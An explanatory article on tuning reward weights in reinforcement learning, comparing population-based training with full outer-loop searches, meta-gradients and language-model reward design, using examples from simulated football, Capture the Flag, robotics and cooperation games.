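# Evolving reward weights during a single training run with population-based training

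## Reward weights and the cost of searching for them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The agent receives the reward as a number after each action, and a person has to write the rule that computes it. In games and robotics, the designer often defines signals for different events, multiplies each by a number called a reward weight, and adds the results. The weights strongly influence what the agent ends up doing. Finding good values takes a lot of computation, because the obvious way to test a set of weights is to train an agent on it from start to finish. Population-based training (PBT), a method that researchers at DeepMind published in 2017, trains many agents side by side and changes settings such as the reward weights during training. Its best-known products are agents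 that win more often than strong human players at Capture the Flag, a team video game.

### A football player with two rewards

In a simulated football match, a program might control one player. Perhaps ten times a second, it receives a description of the pitch and picks an action, such as running in some direction or kicking. Training changes the program's policy, which is the rule it uses to choose an action based on the description. The policy is usually a neural network that gives a probability for each possible action.

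The natural reward is 1 on the step when the player's team scores and 0 on every other step. A learning algorithm does not simply go for the largest next reward. It tries to maximise the return, which is the total of the rewards still to come, with later ones scaled down:

$$R = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ is a number just below 1. At γ = 0.99, the reward for a goal is multiplied by 0.90 if the goal is ten steps away and by 0.05 if it is 300 steps away.

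A reward of this kind is sparse. An untrained agent that moves at random may play many matches without a goal, so every return is zero and the algorithm has no basis for preferring one action to another. Capture the Flag has the same problem, because a five-minute match involves thousands of actions but produces a single result. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, found that an agent trained only on the match result learned nothing.

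Designers therefore add dense rewards, which arrive often and point in roughly the right direction. The football player might also receive something on every step that brings it nearer to the ball:

$$r_t = w_{\text{goal}}\, g_t + w_{\text{ball}}\, b_t$$

Here g is 1 when the team scores, b is 1 when the player gets closer to the ball, and each is 0 otherwise. These two signals are the reward terms, the two w's are their reward weights, and the sum r is the internal reward, which the learning algorithm trains on. But the designer wants to win matches, and that is the final measure, called "fitness" in most of the papers.

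Suppose the designer sets the goal weight to 1 and the ball weight to 0.01, so that a goal is worth as much as a hundred steps of running at the ball, before discounting. A player that taps the ball ahead and runs after it can collect the small reward almost continuously, for a discounted return of about 0.63 over the next hundred steps. A pass that leads to a goal 300 steps later is worth only 0.05, so an algorithm that works correctly will produce a player that chases the ball and does not win. The ball weight has to fall below about 0.0008 before the pass gives a higher return than the chase, and it is hard to say without training a player whether such a weak signal would still teach a beginner to find the ball.

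Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) offered a partial remedy in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They traced some well-known failures of added rewards to the form of those rewards, and gave a form that avoids them. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), called the potential, to every situation s, and the extra reward for moving from s to s′ is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). If Φ is minus the distance to the ball, the player loses as much reward by tapping the ball away as it gains by running after it. Extra rewards of this form don't change which policy is best. In practice, according to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful reinforcement learning in robotics has used simpler added rewards that lack this guarantee. The guarantee also applies only to the best possible policy, and a real agent may still be far from that when training ends.

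### Two nested problems

Write φ₁ to φ_K for the reward terms and w for the list of their weights. Training an agent on a given w is the inner problem:

$$\pi_w \approx \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, \phi_{k,t}\right]$$

The result, π_w, is the policy that training arrives at when the internal reward uses the weights w. Choosing the weights is the outer problem:

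$$w^* = \arg\max_{w}\; F(\pi_w)$$

F is the final measure, such as the probability of winning a match. The discount factor applies only to the inner problem, so a late winning goal can count as much toward F as an early one.

Most of the difficulty comes from the approximation marked by the "≈" sign. Training does not always reach the best policy for the reward it is given, so the best reward to train on may differ from the goal. If it did, the designer could use the final measure itself as the reward and would have no outer problem to solve. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) formalized this idea in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, drawing on evolution, where the measure is reproductive success but animals feel rewards for eating or exploring. Given an agent, a set of possible reward functions and a range of environments, they define the optimal reward as the one under which the agent, as it learns,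 does best on average on the final measure. As long as the set includes the final measure itself, the optimal reward cannot do worse than that one. Their measure covers the agent's whole life, including the early stages of learning, whereas the designer of a game-playing agent usually cares only about how well it plays after training.

In Singh, Lewis and Barto's main experiment, an agent spent 75,000 steps on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its score was the number of steps on which it was not hungry. Drinking added nothing to the score, but a thirsty agent could not eat. They tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which gave a value between −1 and 1 to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Many of them beat the best reward based on hunger alone, and all of those included a penalty for thirst. Performance peaked at a penalty of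 0.04, and only penalties close to that value improved on the hunger-only reward. Some rewards kept the agent free of thirst for far longer than the best reward did, but the agent scored badly because they made avoiding thirst too attractive.

A year later, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) reported an experiment even closer to weight tuning, since its reward had just two weighted terms. A simulated bird looks for worms at the ends of three corridors and can see a worm only when it reaches it. One term rewards eating, and the other rewards actions the bird has not taken recently in the same place. With all the weight on eating, the bird ate an average of 1.1 worms in a lifetime of 10,000 steps. It got stuck because it planned with a faulty model that predicted food where the bird had met food before. A bird that moved at random ate 60.5.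 With the best weights the search found, 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on novelty, the bird ate 408.7. Few designers would have chosen those weights by hand. The faulty model makes this an extreme case, though, so the gap is little guide to how large the gain would be elsewhere.

Singh and colleagues explain such results by the agent's limits. A good reward makes up for a lifetime too short to learn everything, or for a model that cannot represent where the food is. For the same reason, they argue that potential-based rewards, which don't change the best policy, offer limited help to an agent that will never reach that policy. This means the best weights depend on the agent and its training budget as well as on the task, so a designer who changes the network or the learning algorithm may have to search again.

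### What one candidate costs

No formula gives F(π_w) for a new w. The designer has to train an agent on those weights and then measure how it does.

This is feasible in a small grid world. For another experiment in the 2010 paper, Singh and colleagues evaluated 54,000 reward functions, averaging each over 200 sampled environments, for a total of more than ten million simulated lifetimes. They did not try to make the search efficient. Such a brute-force search isn't feasible with large neural networks. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) note in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, which introduced PBT, that a single training process can take days, weeks or even months.

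The number of candidates also grows quickly with the number of weights. The Capture the Flag agents had reward weights for thirteen kinds of game event, and trying three values for each would make about 1.6 million combinations. One run per combination may not be enough, because reinforcement learning can stall or collapse after unlucky exploration, which can make a good set of weights look bad.

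The weights also need not stay the same throughout training. A football player first needs to learn to find the ball, and later when to leave it to a teammate. If a setting can change at every step, the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the length of training. Jaderberg and colleagues note that practitioners commonly hold the setting constant or fix a simple schedule in advance, and even then they have to search over the possible values.

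The search is harder when agents learn alongside one another. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek, 2020) explains that each agent is part of the others' environment, so the best reward for any one of them shifts as the others improve, and a search has no fixed point to settle on. The paper also notes that the two nested loops take a great deal of computation to run. It drops the outer loop and derives a reward directly from the final measure, which in its simulations is the survival and reproduction of an agent's genes. This works only where the final measure yields a reward often enough to learn from, which the result of a football match does not.

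### Spreading the search over one run

PBT keeps the outer search but no longer trains every candidate from scratch. It begins like a random search, with many agents training in parallel under different, randomly chosen settings. The method periodically compares the agents on the final measure, replaces a weak agent's network and settings with those of a stronger one, and makes small random changes to the copied settings before training continues. Each new set of weights is therefore tested over a short further stretch of training, on an agent that can already play. The whole search takes no longer than one training run, although it needs enough computing power to train all the agents at once. Jaderberg and colleagues used between 10 and 80 in their reinforcement-learning experiments. However, the short trials favour settings that improve performance quickly.

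Researchers combined learning with evolution long before PBT. In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) simulated creatures that each had two neural networks. One network chose the creature's actions. The other evaluated its situation, and learning used those evaluations to adjust the first network during the creature's life. Evolution set the starting weights of both networks, but the evaluating network stayed fixed for life, so each creature inherited something close to its own reward function. Learning and evolution together did better than either alone at producing populations that survived to the end of the simulation.

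In that scheme, evolution supplies only the starting values, and each creature must learn from there. PBT also passes on the learned network, which is why it needs less computation. Biologists call the inheritance of acquired traits Lamarckian, and Jaderberg and colleagues list Lamarckian evolutionary algorithms among the methods that PBT resembles.

Their 2017 paper dealt with training settings in general, especially learning rates, but one of its experiments also tuned a reward coefficient. Agents played four Atari games and received an extra reward that they generated internally. PBT adjusted the coefficient of that reward, the learning rate and a setting that controls how random the agent's actions are. The best agent's average score was 181 per cent of human performance, against 147 per cent for a random search with the same number of agents. Because PBT changed three settings at once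 and weak agents also copied better networks, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward coefficient. The following year, the Capture the Flag project used PBT to evolve the weights of all thirteen game events.

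## Choosing between one evolving run and repeated full runs

If one training run takes T steps, an outer-loop search that does a full run for each of K sets of reward weights takes K × T steps in total. Many of these runs can happen in parallel, but choosing new candidates based on earlier results means waiting for some runs to finish. A search with R successive rounds therefore lasts R times as long as a single run.

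PBT with a population of N agents, its members, costs N × T steps plus the cost of measuring how good they are:

$$C_{\text{PBT}} = N\left(T + \frac{T}{\Delta}\,e\right)$$

Here Δ is the selection interval, the amount of training between one comparison of members and the next, and e is the number of steps it takes to evaluate one member. The second term can be substantial. In *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025) trained 32 simulated robots and tested each on 512 episodes after every million steps. If an episode lasts 1,000 steps, the tests add about half as much simulation again, although a step takes less computation when the agent does not learn from it. Jaderberg and colleagues avoided nearly all of this extra computation in Capture the Flag by using the results of the training games to give each agent an Elo rating, a skill score that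 predicts how often one player beats another.

PBT finishes as quickly as a single run only if each member of the population has its own hardware. Doulazmi and colleagues' 32 agents shared two graphics processors, which together simulated about a million steps a second. Their longest experiment, at 3 billion steps per agent, took about 30 hours. A single agent using both processors could have finished much sooner. On one machine, then, training a population takes more time as well as more computation than training a single agent.

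### What 13,500 short trials are worth

In the Capture the Flag project, each of the 30 agents played about 450,000 games, with at least 1,000 games between changes to its settings. Each agent's settings could therefore change at most about 450 times, or 13,500 times across the whole population, using the compute of 30 full runs. An outer-loop search that gave each of 13,500 candidates a full run would use 450 times as much compute. If a run took a week and 30 could run at once, that search would take more than eight years.

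However, PBT tests each change much less thoroughly than a full run would. A change may get as few as 1,000 of a run's 450,000 games, or about 0.2 per cent, before the next can replace it. Many changes also don't affect the reward. Each of the 13 reward weights had a 5 per cent chance of mutating, so the probability that a change altered at least one was 1 − 0.95¹³, or about 49 per cent. PBT therefore made at most about 6,600 trials of new reward weights.

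Even those trials measure less than full runs do. A full run shows how good an agent becomes when it trains on a set of weights from the beginning, while a PBT trial shows only whether an agent that has already played, say, 200,000 games under other weights improves over the next 1,000. Since the best weights can change as an agent improves, the result applies only to that stage of training. Chance also affects a trial more. Even if all 1,000 games counted toward an estimate of the agent's win rate, the standard error would be about 1.6 percentage points, enough to hide a small improvement. The trials also resemble one another, because each new set of weights is a small change to a set that has already survived. They therefore test only weights near at most 30 starting points, and near fewer as copies of the best agents spread.

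On the other hand, PBT wastes less training. When a trial succeeds, its games count toward the final agent's training, whereas an outer-loop search discards every agent but the best one.

### What outer-loop searches have cost and found

Researchers have run large outer-loop searches where a single run is short. In *Learning Navigation Behaviors End-to-End with AutoRL*, Chiang, Faust and colleagues (2018) searched for rewards to teach a simulated robot to navigate a building with a laser range sensor. For the task of driving to a goal, the reward had six weighted terms, including ones for collisions, turning and the remaining distance. They scored each trained agent on whether the robot reached the goal. They trained 1,000 agents, 100 at a time, for 5 million steps each. The first 100 used random weights, and an optimisation algorithm then chose new weights based on the results so far.

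Each agent took about 12 hours to train, so ten rounds should take five days, but Chiang and colleagues report 12 days. Much of the difference may be due to the second phase of their search, in which they held the reward fixed and tuned the size of the network's layers.

The agent this process produced scored 0.90 on the final measure for driving to a goal in its training environment, against 0.54 for an agent with hand-tuned settings. For following a path, the scores were 0.56 and 0.26. The gaps were smaller in three buildings the robots had never seen, where success rates were 89 against 86.5 per cent for driving to a goal and 98.7 against 88.3 per cent for following a path. The hand-tuned robots tended to twirl as they drove, which made their routes longer. Since the search changed both the reward and the network, these comparisons do not show how much the reward weights alone contributed.

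The search produced a short list of reward weights that anyone can reuse. For driving to a goal, the weight on arriving was 16.081 and the collision weight was −0.120. For following a path, the collision weight was −34.158. A designer would be unlikely to guess that two tasks for the same robot need such different collision penalties.

Faust, Francis and Mehta (2019), in *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning*, used the same approach on four simulated bodies that had to walk or stand up. Despite the title, no agent inherits another's network, so the method is an outer-loop search. They again trained up to 1,000 agents on 100 workers, and gave the same budget to a search that kept the standard reward and tuned learning settings such as the learning rate. Tuning the reward did better on all four tasks with the soft actor-critic (SAC) algorithm, but on only two with proximal policy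 optimisation (PPO). The largest gain with SAC, 489 per cent, was on Humanoid, the most complex body, when the final measure was distance travelled. In some cases the agents with tuned rewards learned more slowly than those with the standard reward and peaked only near the end of training, so a search that judged them early might have discarded them.

Tuning only the reward weights or only the learning settings is also risky, because the best weights can depend on the learning settings. Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues showed this in *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape* (2024) using LunarLander, a small game in which a probe has to land quickly. They paired one reward weight with one learning setting at a time, tried 100 values of each, and trained ten agents with every combination. The best weight for the distance term changed a lot with the learning setting,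 while the best weight for the probe's tilt hardly changed.

They then searched over both kinds of setting together. The search had a budget equal to 133 full runs with PPO or 80 with SAC, and it took between 4 and 120 hours depending on the task. These are some of the median scores, where higher is better:

| Task and algorithm | Default settings | Only reward weights tuned | Only learning settings tuned | Both tuned |
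|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, PPO | 4,196 | 4,464 | 4,826 | 5,433 |
| Humanoid, SAC | 3,273 | 5,284 | 4,881 | 6,033 |
| Wipe (a robot arm cleans a table), SAC | 101 | 108 | 132 | 136 |
| Ant, PPO | 6,785 | 6,706 | 8,111 | 8,049 |

The joint search did best on Humanoid and was at or near the top elsewhere. In most cases it matched the better of the two separate searches after using about a third of its budget. But on Ant with PPO, tuning the reward weights did not help, and on Wipe most of the gain came from the learning settings. Dierkes and colleagues also came close with a simpler method, drawing the weights at random and using the optimiser only for the learning settings, which gave a median score of 5,913 on Humanoid with SAC. The finding that the two kinds of setting interact counts in favour of PBT, which normally changes both during training.

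The result of an outer-loop search also takes little compute to check. Dierkes and colleagues trained ten new agents from scratch with the best settings from each search. To check whether a PBT result was lucky, one has to rerun the whole population.

PBT can save little computation when there is only one weight to choose and runs are short. In *IncentRL*, Wu, Kang and Yin (2026) searched for a single coefficient that scaled the penalty an agent received for being far from its target. They drew candidate values from a probability distribution, trained a new agent for each value and random seed, and shifted the distribution toward the values that worked. On a puzzle with a key and a locked door, agents trained with a coefficient of 0.01 succeeded 98 per cent of the time after two million steps, compared with 90.5 per cent without the penalty. Each figure is an average over only three agents,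 and Wu and colleagues call their experiments descriptive.

### Rewards written by language models

All these searches adjust numbers in a formula written by a person. Since 2023, researchers have also used language models to write the formula. In the best-known early system, Eureka, by Ma and colleagues, a language model writes reward functions as code, a learning algorithm trains agents on them, and the model uses the results to improve them. Eureka can add terms the designer never thought of, whereas PBT in its usual form can only reweight existing terms. But Eureka is still an outer-loop search, and it takes a lot of compute because every candidate gets its own training run, whether or not it shows promise.

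Later systems used more evolutionary techniques. In *REvolve* (2024), GPT-4 mutates and recombines reward functions, and human feedback determines which are fittest. This makes the method usable for tasks such as driving, where people can recognise good behaviour more easily than they can define it. *LaRes* (2025) combines language-model reward search with evolutionary reinforcement learning, and *WATERFALL* (2026) includes evolutionary reward design in an automated training workflow.

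### Comparisons at equal cost

A fair test gives PBT and the alternatives the same total amount of training. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu, 2023) did this for learning settings. It compared two descendants of PBT, called PB2 and BGT, with random search and DEHB. PB2 chooses new settings with a statistical model instead of mutating them at random as PBT does, and BGT can also change the design of the network. DEHB is an evolutionary method that stops weak runs early, and Dierkes and colleagues later used it for their own search.

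On three video games from the Procgen benchmark, with a budget of 16 full runs, DEHB had the best average rank at 1.7. PB2 tied at 2 with the settings published by the game agent's designers, who had used 810 runs to choose them. Random search ranked 2.7 and BGT was last at 3.8. With 64 runs, DEHB improved to 1.0, while PB2 and BGT were both at 2.7, only slightly ahead of random search at 3. On three simulated robots, DEHB again came first, and BGT found good settings in only one case.

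These results look bad for population-based methods partly because the test measures how well the settings work in new training runs, not how good the original agent was. After each search, Eimer and colleagues trained new agents with the settings it had found, using different random seeds. On Pendulum, a simple balancing task where lower scores are better, PB2's best result during the search was 78, compared with 112 for DEHB. When they trained new agents with the same settings, PB2's score rose to 841 and DEHB's to 151. PB2 might therefore have been the better choice for producing a single good Pendulum agent, but DEHB was better for finding settings to reuse.

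Doulazmi and colleagues distinguish searches for a configuration that will work in many future runs from searches that change settings during training to get the most out of a single model. Comparisons that train new agents favour the first kind of search, while those that take the best agent from the search favour the second. The 2017 Atari comparison, in which PBT beat a random search with the same number of agents, was of the second kind.

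Eimer and colleagues' rankings also have other limitations. A budget of 16 runs allows a population of only 16 if all members train to the end, about half the number in the Capture the Flag project. They note that BGT would probably do better with a larger budget. In their earlier tests, PB2 usually changed its settings no more than once during training, so it made little use of its main advantage over a fixed configuration. Even with 32 agents, Doulazmi and colleagues found that standard PBT can fall behind random search in long runs. None of these experiments tuned reward weights, so they are better evidence of each method's general strengths than of which one finds better rewards.

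### Ways to pay for less than a full run

Several methods reduce the compute needed for an outer-loop search without switching to PBT. The simplest is to stop weak candidates early. Suppose a designer trains 27 sets of reward weights for a ninth of a run, trains the best nine for a third of a run, and gives the best three a full run. Even if every stage starts from scratch, each uses as much compute as three full runs, so the designer screens 27 candidates with the compute of nine full runs. DEHB stops weak candidates early in a similar way and uses evolution to propose new ones. Because each agent trains on the same weights from its first step, its result is a cleaner test of those weights than a trial in PBT.

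The choice depends on whether early results predict late ones. Eimer and colleagues found that good learning settings tend to do well early and bad ones soon fail, so they see no major obstacle to judging a partial run. Rewards may be less predictable. For example, a generous reward for chasing the ball will make a football player look good early on but hold it back later. The late peaks that Faust and colleagues observed also suggest that early results can mislead, though they do not report how often an early cut would have removed the eventual winner.

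*ORSO* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) offers a more flexible version of early stopping. It treats the choice of reward as a bandit problem, like that of a gambler dividing a fixed number of plays among slot machines with unknown payouts. Each candidate reward, which can be a different weighting of the same terms, starts with its own untrained agent. The search then repeatedly picks a candidate, trains its agent a little further, measures that agent on the real task, and updates the estimate of how promising the candidate is. Good candidates receive most of the training. An agent that improves slowly at first is paused, but it keeps its network and can resume later, whereas PBT would overwrite it with a copy of a stronger agent.

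In the ORSO experiments with simulated robots, a language model wrote the candidate rewards. With the same amount of simulated experience, ORSO found rewards that performed 56 per cent better on average than those found by a Eureka-style search, which trains every candidate for a fixed time. It matched the performance of rewards written by human experts, using up to eight times less computation. The learning settings came from earlier work that had tuned them for the human rewards, so if anything the language model's rewards were at a disadvantage.

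Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on how much performance the search can lose by training the wrong candidates. Their proof assumes that the best candidate's accumulated performance is never below any other candidate's, and that its average keeps improving. The guarantee therefore does not cover a reward that starts behind and overtakes the others, the case that worries designers most. The algorithm trains one candidate at a time, which saves computation, but a designer with many idle machines and a deadline may care more about elapsed time.

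A third approach needs only one agent. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, adjust the reward by gradient ascent, the same kind of calculation that adjusts the network. A simplified version for reward weights shows how it works. Let θ be the parameters of the network, and let g_k be the direction in which a small change to θ most increases the return from reward term k. One step of learning on the internal reward, with step size α, gives new parameters:

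$$\theta' = \theta + \alpha \sum_{k} w_k\, g_k$$

The effect of each weight on the final measure F is then:

$$\frac{\partial F(\theta')}{\partial w_k} = \alpha\, \nabla F(\theta') \cdot g_k$$

The product on the right is positive when learning to earn more of term k also improves the final measure, and the algorithm then raises the weight. It lowers the weight when the two conflict. Zheng, Oh and Singh apply the same principle but compute the added reward with a neural network, so their method has many more parameters to adjust.

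These meta-gradients can change the reward continually, using a fraction of the compute a population needs. But they require an estimate of the gradient of F, and a football player that has never scored provides no information about how to score more often. They also account for only one or a few learning steps ahead, an even shorter horizon than PBT's. Eimer and colleagues add that the method needs access to the learning algorithm's internals and increases the computation per step. PBT can treat the algorithm as a black box and needs only a comparison of the agents' performance.

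The methods most similar to PBT revise the reward in rounds and carry the trained policy over. *Efficient Language-instructed Skill Acquisition via Reward-Policy Co-Evolution* (Huang et al., 2024) calls this reward-policy co-evolution. It argues against training every candidate from scratch because that requires a single reward that works at every stage of learning. In its method, a language model writes new rewards based on the best one so far, and the next agents start from a mixture of the best earlier network and random parameters. The random parameters are meant to help the agents learn new behaviour. As in PBT, the final agent has learned from a sequence of rewards, and the last one may not work for an agent trained from scratch.

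Language models might also take over the mutation step in PBT. In *LLMZero* (2026), language-model agents search for ways to train other language models by reinforcement learning, extending one training strategy at a time. As a next step, the paper suggests using a population of parallel runs, with a language model proposing the changes. No one has yet shown that such proposals would be worth their cost in a search for reward weights.

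### Which search to choose

The length of one run often determines which method is practical. With 100 machines and 12-hour runs, ten rounds of an outer-loop search take five days and test 1,000 sets of reward weights from scratch. If a run takes three weeks, the same ten rounds take 30 weeks, whereas PBT finishes in about three. A designer who has the machines but not the 30 weeks can use PBT or a single round of random search. PBT has the advantage of moving machines from failing agents to promising ones during the run, but it risks misjudging an agent that would have improved later.

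PBT is most attractive in games that need a population of players anyway. An agent learning Capture the Flag needs teammates and opponents. It could play with copies of itself, but Jaderberg and colleagues note that this kind of training can be unstable, and they wanted agents that could cope with many different partners. They therefore trained 30 agents together. When a population is already being trained, the reward search adds little more than copying networks and changing a few numbers. In a single-agent task, the designer would otherwise train only one agent, so the search multiplies the compute by the size of the population.

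An outer-loop search is the better choice when the designer wants the reward function itself. A robotics team might need to retrain its agent whenever the hardware changes, or to publish a reward that others can use. A fixed list of weights serves both purposes, although the best weights also depend on the agent and its training budget. PBT instead produces a trained agent and a history of changing weights, and a new agent that follows the same history may not do well. For short runs, it makes sense to tune the learning settings together with the weights and to stop weak candidates early, as Dierkes and colleagues did.

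With only one or two machines, a population loses its advantage in speed, and early stopping or a method like ORSO makes better use of the computation. The same applies if the simulator is slow. *SINDy-RL* (2024) identifies a practical weakness of PBT, which is that it must test many policies in the full environment. One of its experiments instead trained 20 policies in a learned model of the environment, which takes less computation to run, and selected among them after every 50 updates. This works only if the model is accurate enough to rank the policies correctly.

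If the choice is still unclear, a small pilot can help. The designer trains agents with perhaps five different sets of reward weights to the end, measures them regularly on the final measure, and compares their ranking a tenth of the way through with their final ranking. If the ranking barely changes, early stopping is reasonable, and PBT is less likely to discard the wrong agents. If it reverses, the designer should train candidates for much longer before comparing them, or use full runs. Five runs are too few to settle the question, but they take a sixth of the compute of the 30 runs in the Capture the Flag population.

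## Choosing the final measure and the reward terms

PBT can correct a bad reward weight during the run, but not a bad final measure or a poor list of reward terms, because the designer chooses both before training starts and mutation does not change them.

### Keeping the measure out of reach of mutation

The final measure must not depend on anything that mutates. This rules out the internal reward, even though every member already computes it. Take two football players that meet in a match:

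| | Goals | Steps towards the ball | Goal weight | Ball weight | Internal reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player A | 2 | 500 | 1 | 0.001 | 2.5 |
| Player B | 1 | 1,000 | 3 | 0.003 | 6.0 |

A wins the match, but B has more than twice the internal reward. A search that compared internal rewards would replace A with a copy of B. If a mutation then raised both of the copy's weights by 20 per cent, its internal reward would rise to 7.2 with no change in how it plays, and after ten such mutations it would be about 37. Selection would therefore favour larger reward weights and push penalties towards zero, whether or not these changes helped agents win.

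The Capture the Flag project avoided this by comparing agents on match results. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (2018), a study of cooperation, Wang, Hughes and colleagues let PBT evolve part of each agent's reward but compared agents only on the points the game awarded. Software can help keep the final measure separate from the evolving reward terms. In *Population Based Training*, Isaac Sim's guide to running PBT in a robot simulator, the user names the objective in the configuration file, and PBT mutates only the settings on a separate list.

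The rule also covers the conditions under which members earn their scores. *DexPBT* (Petrenko, Allshire and colleagues, 2023) used PBT to train simulated robot arms with many-fingered hands to regrasp, throw and turn objects. According to the survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), training for such tasks often starts with a loose tolerance and tightens it later. If each member tightens its tolerance at its own pace, their success counts are not comparable. A hand that places an object within five centimetres 30 times may be worse than one that places it within one centimetre ten times. The designer has to test members at the same tolerance or give more credit for success at a stricter tolerance.

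### Noise, cost and changing opponents

Because selection favours the highest scores, it can easily pick a member that was only lucky. Suppose 32 members all have a true win rate of 50 per cent, and the designer measures each over 100 games. The standard error is 5 percentage points, so the luckiest member will show a win rate of about 60 per cent on average. The search would then copy that member even though it is no better than the rest.

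Averaging over more games reduces the noise but makes the measure slower to respond. Wang and colleagues scored agents with a running average in which each new episode counted for 0.1 per cent. This is about as steady as a plain average over 2,000 episodes, but after the weights change, the new results take nearly 700 episodes to make up half of the score. They therefore waited 4 million steps, or 4,000 episodes, before evolution. By then, the older results make up less than 2 per cent of the average.

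Ratings involve the same trade-off. Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, trained teams of two in simulated football and chose a very small step size for their Elo ratings because match results were so noisy. A win between equally rated players moved each rating by 0.05 points. Two players who met only each other would need at least 200 matches to reach a 20-point gap, which corresponds to a predicted win rate of 53 per cent for the higher-rated player.

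Both measures use training games, so they need no extra simulation. But results in training games also depend on random exploration and on which opponents an agent happened to meet. Separate tests remove these influences, though the extra simulation they require limits how often the designer can compare members.

A rating is also relative to the current population. If every agent improves or worsens by the same amount, no rating changes. To measure progress, the designer needs opponents that stay the same. In their evaluation tournaments, Jaderberg and colleagues fixed one scripted bot's rating at 1,000 and rated all other players relative to it.

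A player's rating also depends on the mix of opponents. Liu and colleagues point out that a player that always chooses rock in rock-paper-scissors will get a high rating if enough scissors players join the tournament. In a population of 20 scissors players, five rock players and five paper players, rock scores 76 per cent, counting draws as half, and paper scores 24 per cent. Selection would copy rock players until paper became the better choice. Liu and colleagues found such a cycle among their own football teams.

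Team games need a further assumption, because the result depends on several players. Jaderberg and colleagues treated a team's strength as the sum of its members' ratings, and compared two agents by predicting the result of a match between two copies of one and two copies of the other. Training never included such a match, because the four players were always different agents. An agent that plays badly alongside its own copy, perhaps because both rush for the same flag, could therefore be rated too highly.

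### Flaws that selection will find

Selection optimises whatever the measure counts, even where the measure is flawed. If the measure is goals scored, a 6–5 defeat counts for more than a 1–0 win, and the population will neglect defence. Liu and colleagues sensibly used wins and losses, with a draw worth half a win, but under this rule a player that drew every match would get the same rating as one that won half and lost half against the same opponents. A designer who dislikes cautious football would have to change the measure, because no reward weight can correct a flaw in it.

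Copying makes such flaws more serious, because once one member finds a way to score well without playing well, the search spreads its network and weights through the population. It helps to watch the agents play and to record results that selection doesn't use. Wang and colleagues, for example, tracked how equally players shared the rewards, how often they punished one another, and how long their food lasted.

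### Whose success counts

In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the results depended heavily on whether the measure counted an individual's success or the group's. They used two games in which five players move around a grid for 1,000 steps and selfish play harms everyone.

In Cleanup, players earn a point for each apple they collect. Waste builds up in a separate aquifer and slows and eventually stops the growth of new apples. A player can leave the field to clean the aquifer, but this earns nothing. Each episode starts with no apples and no growth, so someone has to clean before anyone can collect apples. In Harvest, apples grow back only where there are others nearby, so players who strip a patch bare destroy it. In both games, a player can give up one point to make another player lose 50.

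The agents learned from the game's points plus an added reward from a very small neural network. The network calculated this reward from the recent earnings of all five players, with older earnings fading by 2.5 per cent per step. PBT mutated the network's 14 adjustable values as it would mutate reward weights. Depending on those values, an agent could gain or lose reward when other players did well.

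In the simplest version, each of the 50 agents had its own reward network, and PBT compared agents on their own points. In another version, the reward networks formed a separate population, and all five players in an episode shared one. PBT evaluated that reward network on the group's total points, but still evaluated each policy network on its player's own points.

Wang and colleagues also varied which agents played together. In random matchmaking, they drew any five agents. In assortative matchmaking, they ranked agents by how cooperative they had recently been and grouped similar ones together. In Cleanup, the ranking used the number of steps spent cleaning, and in Harvest, it favoured agents that had earned less than the average.

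| Reward network | Matchmaking | Group's total in Cleanup | Group's total in Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random | Near 0 | About 400 |
| None | Assortative | No better | No better |
| One per agent | Random | No better | Moderately better |
| One per agent | Assortative | Very high | Very high |
| Shared by the group | Random | As high as assortative | As high as assortative |

To see why the failures happen, suppose one player's reward network makes it spend half its time cleaning. The cleaner collects 20 apples and the other four players collect 45 each, for a group total of 200. If PBT compares individual scores, it ranks the cleaner last and replaces it with a copy of an agent that does not clean. When no cleaners are left, everyone scores zero. If PBT instead compares reward networks on the group's total, the network that led to cleaning scores 200 and survives.

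Assortative matchmaking also solves the problem, because cleaners then play with other cleaners and share the benefits. However, it requires a reliable signal of how cooperative each agent is, which most environments do not provide. The shared reward network achieved the same results without such a signal. It also matched an earlier hand-designed reward intended to make agents averse to inequality.

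The evolved networks differed between the games. In Cleanup, Wang and colleagues concluded that it was enough for agents to receive reward when others did. Harvest seemed to need a more complex reward, with two large values of opposite sign, perhaps to stop others from overusing the apples. A variant that used players' expected future rewards instead of their recent ones did worse and was less stable, probably because agents first had to learn to predict those rewards.

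These are small games, and the agents knew one another's rewards exactly, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. The error bands in their plots show variation among the agents in a population. Those agents copy one another, so the bands are a poor guide to whether a second run would end the same way. Still, the scores ranged from near zero to very high, a large difference that fits what evolutionary theory predicts.

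In a team game, the final measure should be the team's performance. In football, for example, a search that compared players on their own goals would tend to remove the ones that pass.

### What the list of terms leaves out

PBT can only reweight the reward terms it is given, but those terms do not have to cover every desirable behaviour. An agent playing football can learn to pass without a term for passing, provided that passing leads to goals often enough for the learning algorithm to reinforce it. A missing term matters when the agent would not discover the behaviour from its other rewards.

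Some reward terms in robotics have had to be replaced. In AnyRotate, a project in which a robot hand learned to rotate objects, agents could not learn from a reward for angular velocity when the task involved several axes. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, the project replaced it with a reward for following a moving target. Another project, RotateIt, had to add training on examples from agents that had each mastered a single axis. A search that only adjusted the original term's weight would probably have failed in both cases.

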